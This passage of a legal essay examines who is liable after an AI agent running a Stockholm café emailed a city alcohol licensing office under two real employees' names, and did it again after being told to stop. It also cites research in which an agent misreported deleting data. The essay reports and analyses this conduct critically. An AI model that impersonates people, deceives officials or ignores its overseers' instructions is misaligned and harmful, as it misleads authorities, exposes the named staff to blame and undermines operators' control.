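# Liability when an AI agent impersonates staff to obtain regulatory approvals

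## The Stockholm café case and who could be liable

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending emails or filing forms. Some companies now use agents to deal with public authorities, for example to register a business or apply for a permit. In spring 2026, an agent running a café in Stockholm wrote to the city's alcohol licensing office under the names of people who worked for the company behind it. This was impersonation, because those people had not sent the messages, and it raises the question of who is liable when the sender is a program. The operator, the company that set the agent to work and gave it accounts and tasks, could be liable (EU law calls it the "deployer"). So could the developer, which trained and supplied the underlying model. The employees whose names appeared might also have to answer for the messages, at least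 at first, and it is possible that no one is liable.

### The café and the emails

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, ran the café. Y Combinator, an investor in the company, says in its profile *Andon Labs* that the firm was founded in 2023, has a team of ten and aims to build "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The firm had already put agents in charge of a vending machine and a San Francisco shop. "We signed a lease for a space at Norrbackagatan 48," the company wrote in its blog post of 4 May 2026 (quoted in lukaspetersson, *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*). It then handed the lease to an agent it called Mona.

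Mona ran on Gemini, Google's AI model. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) lists the starting instructions that Hanna Petersson, a member of the company's technical staff, described to the Associated Press: try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details alone, and ask for new tools if needed. The listed instructions don't cover whose name the agent should sign on letters. Mona then arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertised for staff. The café opened in mid-April, on 18 April according to Business Today (2026).

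The emails to the licensing office date from the set-up period or the first two weeks of trading, the span that the company's post covers. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (15 May 2026), which draws on the post, Mona wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under the names of two people who worked for Andon Labs, because it expected a quicker answer if the sender seemed to be human. It used the second employee's name after someone had told it to stop.

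The evidence is therefore, in effect, a secondhand account of the operator's own admission. The core of the story is probably true, since companies seldom invent misconduct by their own systems, although Andon Labs does gain attention from vivid failures and calls the café a controlled environment for exposing them. A court would want much more evidence. Nobody has published the emails, so it is unclear whether they formed part of an application or only asked about one, and whether the false name appeared only in the signature or also in the sender's address. Signing an employee's name to a request for an update is less serious than giving an assurance in that person's name about who will run the bar. It is also unclear whether the employees had agreed to any use of their names, who gave the order to stop, and whether the office ever learned that it had been corresponding with software.

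It is also unclear why Mona repeated the behavior. Petersson blamed its ordering mistakes on its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. An instruction to stop could have dropped out of that window, as old napkin orders did. This is a guess, but it matters because an operator who knows that its agent forgets instructions is in a different position from one whose agent unexpectedly disregards them.

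### The two permits

No one has reported any impersonation in the separate application for an outdoor seating permit. According to the company's account, quoted in a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Mona applied through a Swedish police e-service that did not require BankID. The agent attached a sketch of the seating that it had generated without having seen the street. The police sent the sketch back for revision, and the application eventually succeeded.

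People in Sweden use BankID, an electronic identity, to log in to shops, health services and many other services. Briefly's *Sweden developing state-issued alternative to BankID* explains that getting one requires a bank account. The state has been preparing its own electronic identity, Sverige-id, which foreign residents could also obtain. If the police service had required BankID, a human would have had to log in or lend the agent a login, and the application would have carried that person's identity. Ordinary email involves no such check. The flaws in a poor drawing of a pavement were easy to see, but an official at the licensing office had little reason to doubt an employee's name at the end of a message.

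It is not publicly known whether the city granted an alcohol licence. The permits Brooks listed on 11 May covered only food handling and outdoor seating. The rules at the time also made a licence unlikely. Until 1 June 2026, a permanent permit to serve alcohol required a kitchen and food service, according to *Food service requirement abolished*, a notice on Verksamt, the Swedish state's website for businesses. The café had no stove, but it did have a high-speed oven, which may or may not have been enough. That requirement no longer applies, so a new application would have a better chance than the one Mona wrote about.

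### The company behind the agent, and the authorities

Andon Labs says "we" signed the lease, but that does not establish which legal entity did. *When Your Boss Is a Bot*, from The Northern Voices, notes that the café's website names Vectorview AB, a Swedish limited company, as the operating company. The two names are connected, since the web address of Y Combinator's Andon Labs profile contains "vectorview". PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs formally employs all the workers. No published account identifies the tenant on the lease or the applicant on any permit.

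This gap matters because a licensing office can refuse a permit only to the company that applies for it and withdraw one only from the company that holds it. Anyone claiming damages also needs to know whether to sue a small Swedish company or the American business connected with it. If the impersonated employees worked for one company and the agent wrote on behalf of the other, the case becomes even harder. Until the lease or an application becomes public, "the operator" has to refer to both companies.

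Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in June that Sweden's labour-protection authorities had examined the café and that it had passed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). That is the only official check on record, and it did not concern the emails. The café also appears in a public monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. The entry, *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), is an AI-generated summary about working conditions and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. No fine, prosecution, lawsuit or licensing decision over the impersonation has come to light. The café was still trading in November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days.

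### Who stands to lose

The operator has the most at stake: its present and future approvals, its money, and its standing with every other authority it deals with. It may have little money left to lose in the café itself. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that by June the agent had run its starting 300,000 kronor down to 18,486. It also reports that one Andon employee lived nearby to help with the till and technical problems but rarely came by. A prosecutor may also investigate the individuals who set up the agent or knew what it was doing.

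Google developed the model that produced that spring's emails. Andon Labs had moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT 5.5 by June, but OpenAI is not responsible for messages an earlier model produced. Google had no reported part in the café's dealings with the city. Claims against it would be that the model was defective or that the company supplied it carelessly, and they would come either from third parties or from an operator trying to pass on its own liability.

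The two employees are both potential suspects and potential victims. An official who finds something false in the correspondence will look first to the person who appears to have signed it. That person may then have to prove that they didn't write it, and may have to deal with the same official in a later job. Working for the operator does not by itself make someone a party to what its software sends.

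The immediate loss to the licensing office is time, and Willison complained that the café took time from people who had never agreed to take part. Accuracy matters more in the long run. Stockholms kommun, the city's government, opposed the change in the kitchen rule partly because the cost of a kitchen obliges applicants to disclose their financing and business plan, which helps officials catch rogue or criminal operators before issuing a permit. This vetting depends on officials knowing who they are corresponding with. An official who believes a staff member is handling the matter will assume that a human knows the premises and can answer for them.

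Rival cafés and bars could lose a place in the queue if a human name really does bring a faster reply, and could lose some customers if a licence follows. The café took 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks, so any diverted trade was tiny, and a competitor would struggle to prove it. Licensing also protects the public. In the same response, the city warned of effects on public order, safety and health if deregulation went too fast. An unsuitable operator with a licence could injure people who have never heard of the emails. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, raised a similar concern with Brooks, asking who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning.

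### What can follow in law

An email sent under a false name can have four legal consequences. Each has its own test, and they can fall on different people, so a party may avoid one and still face another.

A company is bound by a statement when a court or authority treats it as the company's own. Suppose Mona, writing as an employee, had told the office that the café would stop serving alcohol at ten. If that statement binds the operator, the office can hold the operator to it, and the operator cannot reply that a program made the promise. Nobody needs to have lost money or done anything blameworthy. Whether the company is bound depends on its link to the person, or apparent person, who made the statement. The employee is not ordinarily bound by a statement that someone else signed with the employee's name without permission.

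Damages are money paid to someone who has suffered a loss. The claimant has to show the loss, its cause, and a legal ground for making this defendant pay. That ground may be direct liability for the defendant's own wrong, such as careless supervision of the agent, or vicarious liability, under which one party pays for another's wrong without being at fault, as employers do for their employees. Claims in the Stockholm case are weakest on loss. An employee who spent a week clearing their name has something to claim for, but a city official who answered an email sooner than necessary has very little.

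By contrast, the state can fine or imprison someone for deceiving an official even if the deception caused no loss. For serious offences, however, the prosecutor generally has to prove mens rea, the state of mind that the offence requires, such as knowledge that a statement was false. Criminal courts do not try software, and no one has suggested that a human at Andon Labs decided on the first impersonation. By the time of the second, someone had known enough to forbid impersonation. It is hard to say whether that knowledge would be enough for a conviction, because the person who had it was trying to prevent the act.

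Finally, an authority can refuse an approval, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. It considers whether the applicant is fit to hold the approval, and it can often act on carelessness that no criminal court would punish. According to a guide from Huddinge Municipality (2022), just south of Stockholm, licence holders must still report changes that may affect supervision after a licence is granted, including changes in the company that holds it, and municipal staff can carry out inspections. If Stockholm never granted Mona's café an alcohol licence, there is none to withdraw, but the emails could still count against the operator the next time it applies. For a business that depends on permits, this may be a greater worry than a claim for damages.

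### Swedish law and the common law

Swedish law governs the actual case. The licensing office is a Swedish authority that grants and withdraws permits under the national Alcohol Act. Swedish criminal law applies to offences committed in Sweden, which would probably include deceiving a Stockholm official by email, even if the server was abroad. For most private claims, the EU's Rome II Regulation applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, and nearly all the losses described above would occur in Sweden.

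However, people usually frame the question in terms of the common law of agency, the largely judge-made law on acting through others in the United States, England and some other countries. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for another person or company, called the principal, and under the principal's control. An AI agent is not a legal agent merely because engineers call it an agent. The common law is still the more useful framework, because its courts have long experience of deciding when a business is responsible for words that someone else wrote, and because Andon Labs and Google are both American companies. The next such email may also well go to an office in San Francisco, where Andon Labs has its shop.

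Sweden handles many of the same problems by statute, chiefly the Contracts Act of 1915 for authority to act and the Tort Liability Act of 1972 for damages, and the results sometimes differ. Under the 1972 Act, a person who has lost only money, without injury or property damage, can generally recover it only if a crime caused the loss. A rival bar that sued over Mona's emails in Stockholm would have to overcome that rule before the court had reason to consider who is liable for an AI agent's actions.

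## Whether the law treats an AI system as an agent

Under current US law, an AI system is not a legal agent. The usual authority is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts and legislatures rely on it heavily, although it is not legislation. Mona does not meet its definition of an agent because Mona is not a person. The operator therefore cannot shift the blame to Mona, but several rules that make one person liable for another's acts do not cover Mona in their current form.

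### Mona and the definition of agency

Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which the legal agent must put the principal's interests first. It requires two persons who both assent to one acting on the other's behalf, and the principal must have control over the agent.

Mona fails the first requirement because it is not a legal person. The Restatement's definition of a person covers individuals, government bodies, and organizations or other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations, according to Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a student note in a Duke University law journal. A company qualifies, which is why it can rent premises and employ staff. Mona cannot own the café's takings, owe rent or be sued over an email. Swedish law likewise gives rights and duties only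 to human beings and to legal persons such as companies and public bodies.

Assent is harder to judge. Andon Labs showed its assent when it handed Mona the lease and told it to run the café profitably. On the agent's side, § 1.01 requires only that the agent "manifests assent or otherwise consents", so outward signs count, and a language model can easily reply that it accepts a job. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human, because someone simply builds it and sets it running. A court would not need to decide whether software can consent, since the assent has to come from a person anyway.

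The café clearly meets only one element, control. The Restatement's commentary, which Desai and Riedl quote, describes control as the principal's continuing capacity to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. Andon Labs could do all three, and it later replaced the underlying model. The second impersonation does not show that control was missing, because human legal agents also disobey, despite their duty under § 8.09 to follow lawful instructions.

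Agency law may still apply to the people and companies around Mona. If the American business ran the café on behalf of the Swedish company, Vectorview AB, it could be Vectorview's legal agent, using Mona as a tool. The staff who wrote Mona's instructions were also acting for a company. Agency law would cover what those people did, including how they set Mona up, but not Mona's own choice to sign an employee's name.

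### Software as an instrument

According to a comment to § 1.04 of the Restatement, which Powell quotes, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. The comment classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", along with animals and inanimate objects. The accompanying notes cite a Massachusetts case that treated a dog as a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute.

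On this view Mona's emails are the operator's own correspondence, produced with an unusual tool. If the licensing office complains, the operator cannot tell it to take the matter up with Mona. But other rules need a second person, and the instrument view removes that person:

- Actual authority, under § 2.01, depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants at the moment of acting. A court can ask whether a human assistant reasonably thought it acceptable to sign a colleague's name. It is unclear what the question would mean for a program.
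- Respondeat superior, under §§ 2.04 and 7.07, makes an employer liable for wrongs that its employees commit, and defines an employee as a kind of agent. If Mona is a tool, no employee has committed a wrong for which the employer could answer.
- The duty to obey, under § 8.09, binds only legal agents. Mona broke no legal duty to Andon Labs when it impersonated someone again after being told to stop.

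Apparent authority may be different, because § 2.03 covers "an agent or other actor". That wording could more easily include software, although its drafters may have meant only persons.

The comparison with a tool is also weaker when the tool does something its user neither wanted nor expected. Someone who types a letter chooses the words, whereas Andon Labs set a goal and Mona wrote the message, including the false name. Holding a company to text its own system sent is fairly easy compared with applying a rule that depends on what someone knew or intended, because the company's staff may have known nothing about the message and the law does not recognize a tool as knowing anything.

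The Restatement's classification may not be permanent, since its comment describes programs as instruments "at present". Powell argues that the comment was written with software that merely follows fixed programming in mind. In Powell's view, systems that can plan and cope with unexpected events no longer fit that description, and the law should recognize them as persons. Failing that, a program could control a limited liability company that has no human members. In this arrangement, known as an algorithmic entity, the company would be the legal person.

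Nothing suggests that Andon Labs set up such a company for Mona. Personhood would also do little for anyone the emails harmed. Mona could not pay damages unless someone gave it money of its own, and the operator would then be able to argue that its agent had exceeded its authority.

### Electronic agents under the E-SIGN Act

Congress applied the word "agent" to software in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, the federal law on electronic signatures. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action, or to respond to electronic records, without an individual reviewing the action or response at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie, which quotes the definition in a client alert, thinks it is broad enough to include modern AI agents. Mona fits the definition if, as the published accounts imply, nobody checked its emails before they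 went out.

Under the Act, a contract or record does not lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form, create or deliver it. A company whose software places an order therefore cannot escape the contract just because no human was involved. But the software's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound." Baker McKenzie reads this as leaving courts to decide when attribution is appropriate. Under the Restatement, a program cannot be an agent, so a court that looks to agency law will have to rely on the instrument view or some other ground.

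If Mona had made the imagined promise about closing the bar at ten to an American licensing office, the promise might be attributed to the operator, whose business it concerned, to the employee, whose name was on it, or possibly even to the developer. The Act prevents each of them from objecting merely that a program wrote the message, but it provides no rule for choosing among them. An employee who never agreed to the use of their name has a good objection unrelated to automation. The operator is the obvious candidate because it put Mona to work on its permits, but that reason comes from outside the Act. The Act might not even cover licence applications, because Congress wrote it mainly for commercial transactions.

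### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In a Canadian case, an airline tried to deny responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for a partial refund. An airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

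In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission." He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there.

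The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's interpretation, but a BBC report attributed it to Air Canada, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) repeated that attribution. According to the decision, the airline never explained why it should escape liability. Its argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a legal agent, because principals are generally liable for what their agents tell customers when acting with authority.

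Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, not under agency law. That claim required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Moffatt proved all five and received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision is persuasive authority at most. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Moffatt had no lawyer, and the airline's argument was thin. Its reasoning is simple enough for a court elsewhere to adopt, and an operator that blamed Mona for the Stockholm emails would probably get a similar answer. But Air Canada's chatbot appeared on the airline's website and did not pose as a particular employee. Moffatt also lost money by relying on it, while the licensing office has no comparable loss, so the operator could be responsible for Mona's words and still owe the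 office no damages.

### California's bar on the autonomy defence

California has since ruled out the argument by statute. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which began as bill AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which that defence had succeeded, and cited Air Canada's as an example of one that failed.

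Defendants keep their other defences. They may bring evidence about causation (whether their conduct or their system led to the harm), foreseeability (whether a reasonable person would have expected it), and comparative fault, which lets a court divide responsibility according to each party's share of the blame. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even where it was relevant to these questions. The California Legislature's floor analysis notes that senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

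Maggy Krell, the assembly member who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's announcement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee it was a small step that did not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. The second description is closer to the bill's text, because a plaintiff still has to prove every element of a claim.

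If one of the employees whose names Mona used had sued in California, neither Andon Labs nor Google could have argued that Mona acted alone, because Andon Labs used the AI and Google developed it. Andon Labs could still have argued that the emails caused the employee no loss, or that it could not have foreseen the first one. Lack of foreseeability would have been a much weaker defence for the second email, because by then someone had told Mona to stop. Google could have blamed Andon Labs' instructions and supervision, and Andon Labs could have blamed the model. They could have disputed how to divide the liability, but presumably could not have assigned a share to Mona.

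The statute bars a company from arguing in its defence that the model acted by itself, but it permits evidence that nobody could have predicted what the model did, which bears on foreseeability. Courts will still have to separate the two arguments, and a company may offer the same technical testimony for either. The statute also applies to lawsuits over harm to a plaintiff, so it would not determine whether a licensing office should refuse a permit.

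### Whether to extend agency law to AI agents

Most scholars who write about AI agents want a person or company to be legally responsible for what the agents do, but they disagree about whether agency law is a good way to achieve this.

Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to AI systems. They would use it as a specification for software, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Agency law disciplines human agents through the threat of lawsuits and lost pay, which does not deter a program. They also warn that the more independence the law attributes to software, the more companies will try to disown what it does, and they regard Air Canada's argument as a predictable result. They would rely on technical limits and authentication, and would train models to be loyal to users and to disclose when an AI agent is acting.

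Under this approach, Mona's false signature is a design failure. Andon Labs could have built an email system that let Mona write only under its own name, instead of relying on an instruction that Mona might not follow. Desai and Riedl also suggest that AI agents explain any irreversible action before taking it. With that step, someone at Andon Labs could have seen the employee's name on the draft and stopped the email.

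Desai and Riedl's confidence in outside checks comes largely from online shopping, where sellers, platforms and card companies all have reasons to verify a transaction. Ordinary email lacks those checks. Agency law does not help much either, because Desai and Riedl acknowledge that it does not require anyone to disclose that an AI agent is acting.

Other law may sometimes fill that gap. In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose shopping agent had allegedly disguised automated activity as human browsing. According to Baker McKenzie, the court rejected at that stage the argument that a user's permission to access a platform necessarily extends to the user's AI agent. The injunction is on hold pending an appeal. The case concerned computer access, but it suggests that an operator's freedom to write to a licensing office might not extend to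 its software posing as a human.

Desai and Riedl say less about who should be liable for the emails Mona has already sent. They suggest that product liability law may cover harm to third parties. Their approach would help engineers build similar agents, but a court would need other sources to decide who is liable for Mona's emails.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, objects that agency law expects an agent to work for an identifiable principal. Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they persistently influence an AI agent's actions, largely out of sight, even while it works for someone else. Lee argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with them. In the café, Andon Labs gave Mona its job, but Google's training helped determine how Mona did it. When Andon Labs later switched to an OpenAI model, it remained the café's operator, but the shadow principal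 changed from Google to OpenAI.

Lee wants to adapt agency law to this arrangement. That would give a court a reason to examine Google's part in the emails as well as the operator's, but it would not by itself make Google liable. Lee describes the developer's influence as incomplete, and no one has shown that Google's training encouraged Mona to impersonate staff. Andon Labs chose the model, the task and the accounts that Mona could use.

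Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, see the same division of control but are more pessimistic. They argue that AI agents cannot meet four duties that a legal agent owes:

- Loyalty requires an agent to act only for its principal. A model also follows its developer's training and policies, which the user may never see.
- Disclosure requires an agent to report important facts. In one case that the paper describes, an AI agent said it had deleted some names that were still in its working context. If a manager had asked Mona whether it had stopped impersonating people, its answer might have been just as unreliable.
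- Care requires the competence of a reasonable agent in the same role. No professional standard yet exists for an AI agent that applies for permits.
- Obedience requires an agent to follow lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones. The paper cites research in which models missed more instructions as constraints multiplied or conversations grew longer. That fits the guess that Mona's order to stop dropped out of its context window.

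This is good evidence that Mona would make a poor legal agent, but it does not prove that Mona could not be one. A human agent who ignores instructions is in breach of duty but is still a legal agent. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, makes the better argument that AI agents lack legal personhood and cannot form agreements, hold property or forfeit licences. It concludes that the company providing an AI service should count as the legal agent and take full responsibility for what the AI does. This would work for a firm that runs AI agents for clients. It fits the café less well because, unless Andon Labs was acting for the Swedish company, it seems to have been running Mona for itself.

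The earlier version also argues that no agency arises when an AI coding tool updates its user's blog, because the tool works under the user's name instead of its own. Mona also wrote under other people's names, but a blogger chooses to publish through the tool, and there is no evidence that the two employees chose to write through Mona.

Another group would let courts adapt agency law case by case. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, takes this position in *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional newsletter post that he describes as speculative. He argues that nobody can anticipate every problem well enough to design a complete legal framework in advance. Under his proposal, AI models would be tools, and users would be responsible for what their models do, including crimes, unless a model "wildly violates" the scope of its "employment". The user agreement, the model's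 standing instructions and the user's requests would define that scope.

Ball's example of a wild violation is a model that kidnaps an airline executive's son to obtain plane tickets. Signing a colleague's name to get a quicker reply is much closer to the assigned job, so under his test the operator would probably be liable for the first email. The second email is harder to judge because someone had expressly forbidden impersonation, and Ball does not discuss whether breaking a single order is enough to count as a wild violation. If it were, an operator could avoid liability by forbidding every kind of misconduct in its instructions and doing nothing else to prevent it.

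## Apparent authority and messages sent in an employee's name

An operator cannot avoid responsibility for an AI agent's emails just by privately forbidding it to impersonate staff, because apparent authority depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe. Apparent authority lets someone bind a principal when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to think that they may act for it. For example, a shop that lets its manager sign orders must pay for one signed against its instructions if the supplier did not know about those instructions.

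H2O's *Apparent Authority* (2025), part of an open-access law casebook, explains that apparent authority depends on what the outsider believes, not what the agent believes. A court can therefore examine what the operator did and what the licensing official believed without asking what a program believed. Mona also need not be a legal agent if "other actor" in § 2.03 includes software.

### The four requirements

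Suppose the licensing office receives an email from the operator's domain, sent in a real employee's name, promising that the operator will stop serving alcohol at ten. Under §§ 2.03 and 3.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the promise binds the operator only if it meets four requirements.

The operator must have made a manifestation, meaning that it said or did something to indicate that the writer could act for it, such as naming the employee as its contact on an application form. Giving someone a job can also be enough, according to a Restatement comment quoted in *Panamerican Operating, Inc., a Texas Corporation v. Maud Smith Estate* (Rodriguez, 2013), a Texas appeals court decision about an oil and gas lease. A company that puts someone in a post indicates that the person has the authority customary for that post, unless it tells outsiders otherwise. But the official has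 to know that the employee holds the post, and a job title that Mona typed under the employee's name would not be evidence of that.

The official must actually have believed that the writer could make the promise. An official who guessed that a program was writing and doubted that it could commit the café to anything could not rely on the rule.

That belief must also have been reasonable, which depends on the email's content. Any employee can plausibly ask when a decision is due, but a promise about closing time restricts the business for as long as the licence lasts, so a careful official might want it on a signed form.

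Finally, the belief must be traceable to the operator's manifestation. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent. Without this rule, anyone could bind a company by claiming to work for it. A forger's claims, however convincing, therefore never establish authority, because the company had no part in making them.

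### The named employee and the actual writer

The official may well be right that the employee can speak for the operator, but is wrong that the employee wrote the message. A stranger who copies a finance director's signature does not acquire the director's powers. Likewise, the employee's authority cannot by itself make Mona's email binding.

Courts have faced a similar problem in email fraud. *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (Siler, 2018) describes a car dealer that agreed to buy twenty Ford Explorers for about $736,225. A hacker got into the email account of the seller's sales manager and, writing as the manager, asked the buyer to wire the money to an out-of-state bank. The buyer paid and collected the cars. According to Fennemore's *Business Email Compromise Scams*, a law firm's overview of such cases, apparent authority depends on whether the real seller led the buyer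 to trust the fraudster, not on the fraudster's own conduct, and most courts have declined to hold sellers liable on this ground.

The appeals court in the Explorers case looked to commercial law instead. The dealers settled, but the law firm Troutman explains that a judge or jury would otherwise have had to decide whether either dealer's lack of ordinary care had helped the hacker, and then divide the loss according to fault. DAC Beachcroft, a British law firm, describes another payment fraud in which the claimant argued that the fraudster had the defendant's apparent authority. With no evidence of a security failure by the defendant, the court found that the argument had no reasonable prospect of success.

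The operator had chosen Mona to handle the café's permits and had given it the means to write to officials. A court could therefore ask whether the operator had led the office to believe that whoever wrote from this mailbox about this application spoke for the café. If so, the writer's identity would matter much less. A stricter court might reply that the official trusted the employee and had no belief about Mona at all. It would then have to rely on the instrument view, which treats the email as the operator's own. The broader reading seems fairer, since an operator that chose the writer has a weak claim to protection from an official's mistake about who the writer was.

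The named employee's position should still limit what the operator has to honour. If a genuine email from a barista could not commit the café to a closing time, an email that Mona signed with the barista's name should not either.

### A company mailbox as a manifestation

Two American decisions help show how much a company email address proves. In *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc.*, Young (2006) rejected CSX's claim against Recovery Express for $115,757.36. A man named Albert Arillotta had emailed CSX from an address at Recovery Express's domain, saying that he was from that company and from Interstate Demolition. The two businesses shared offices, telephones and apparently email. CSX sold him scrap railcars, which he took, but his check bounced. Recovery Express said that he had never worked for it.

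Young held that Recovery Express's only relevant act was to issue the email address, and that no reasonable person could infer authority from that alone. Otherwise a night watchman with a company email account could make the same contracts as the president. The street address and telephone number in the email did not help CSX, because Arillotta had supplied them himself. Young compared the domain to a business card, a company car or company stationery, none of which courts had treated as enough on its own. *Email address domain name alone not sufficient to cloak agent* (Gelman, 2006) describes the decision as apparently the first on this question.

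Young also thought the email's poor writing should have made CSX suspicious. Language models rarely write that badly, so an official would not get that warning from Mona. Young's other suggested precaution, asking for a formal document before acting, would still work.

The Texas court, by contrast, upheld a finding of apparent authority. PanAmerican had hired Robert Wormser as a contractor to obtain oil and gas leases, and had given him an email address, a cubicle and a telephone line. Its president knew that he was negotiating with the landowner. Wormser wrote of "we" and "our attorney", and nobody told the landowner that Wormser could not close a deal. PanAmerican denied his authority only after the price of oil had fallen sharply. As Rodriguez pointed out, PanAmerican had sent Wormser to do this work, whereas Recovery Express had no formal business relationship with Arillotta. The court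 also rejected PanAmerican's argument that it had no duty to make its contractors disclose the limits of their authority.

The café's situation is closer to the Texas case, because the operator gave Mona the work and the tools and knew that it would contact outsiders, although Wormser wrote under his own name. A court would probably hold the operator to routine statements in ongoing correspondence about its own application. It would be much less likely to enforce a major promise in a first, unexpected email where the domain was the only sign of authority.

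The sending address also matters, but no published account gives it. An employee's own work account would help the office's case most, because companies issue these accounts partly so that outsiders can recognize who is writing. A shared mailbox, or one in Mona's name, would connect the message to the operator but not to the employee whose name was signed. If Mona used an account with an outside email provider, the address would not be evidence of anything the operator had said or done.

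Euronews (2026) reported on 30 April that, according to Andon Labs, Mona had secured the café's permits. That public statement could count as a manifestation that Mona handled permits, but only for an official who knew of it before relying on an email. That official would also have had some reason to doubt that a human employee wrote the email.

Telling Mona to stop did not change what the office could reasonably believe. Under § 3.11, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent has actual authority. Nobody has reported that Andon Labs corrected the first email. The official who received the second email may have noticed a new name, but companies often have several people working on one application.

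### Silence after the first impersonation

If a court found no manifestation, the office could turn to estoppel, which prevents people from denying something that they let others rely on. Section 2.05 applies when an outsider justifiably makes "a detrimental change in position" because they believe a transaction was on someone's account. That person is liable if they caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or if they had notice of the belief and of the risk that others would act on it, but did not take reasonable steps to tell those others the facts.

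The carelessness rule might cover the first email. The operator apparently let Mona write to officials with no check on whose name it signed, although no one has reported an earlier incident that should have warned the operator. Other legal systems may be stricter about estoppel. *Fraudster Lacked Apparent Authority*, a note by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, explains that putting an agent in a position to commit fraud is not decisive in itself, and that there is no estoppel through negligence.

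The notice rule is more relevant to what happened next. Whoever told Mona to stop knew that the office had received an email in an employee's name. If that person's knowledge counts as the company's, the operator had notice and should have written to the office, because telling Mona to stop did not inform the office of the problem. A one-line correction would have been enough.

But § 2.05 concerns the belief that a transaction was on the operator's account, and that belief was true, because the emails were about the café's business. The office was wrong about who had written them. Estoppel could therefore stop the operator from disowning the first email after staying silent about it. It could probably do the same for the second, because by then the operator knew that the office might take such messages as the café's. Estoppel would not penalize the operator for concealing the author's identity,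 and it would have no effect if the operator accepted both emails as its own.

The office would also have to show that it had changed its position for the worse. Answering an email a few days early hardly counts. Much better examples would be granting a licence it would otherwise have refused, or cancelling an inspection because "the employee" had said a problem was fixed. Neighbours might also have a case if they dropped an objection because of the promise to close at ten and then missed the deadline for reviving it. There is no evidence of such reliance in Stockholm.

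Some courts require harmful reliance even for apparent authority. Section 2.03 does not mention it, but the Ninth Circuit's instruction requires a party to prove it. So in a federal case in California, an office that had merely replied sooner might be unable to use either rule.

Section 2.06, on undisclosed principals, does not help. A principal is undisclosed when the outsider does not know that the agent is acting for someone else. Mona concealed who was writing the emails, but the licensing office presumably knew that they were written for a company's café. The section also refers only to "an agent", without adding "or other actor".

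Section 2.06(2) might become relevant if Vectorview AB had applied for a permit while secretly acting for the American company. Vectorview would then be the agent and the American company the undisclosed principal. Under that section, the American company could not rely on private limits it had placed on Vectorview's authority. Mona's use of an employee's name would be irrelevant to that argument.

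### The misleading letter in Hydrolevel

Under § 7.08 of the Restatement, a principal is also liable for damages if its agent uses apparent authority to commit or conceal a tort, a civil wrong such as fraud. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025) gives the example of a seller who tells customers that an agent will help sell a bicycle. If the agent lies that the bicycle is made of vibranium, a fictional metal, the seller is liable for the fraud.

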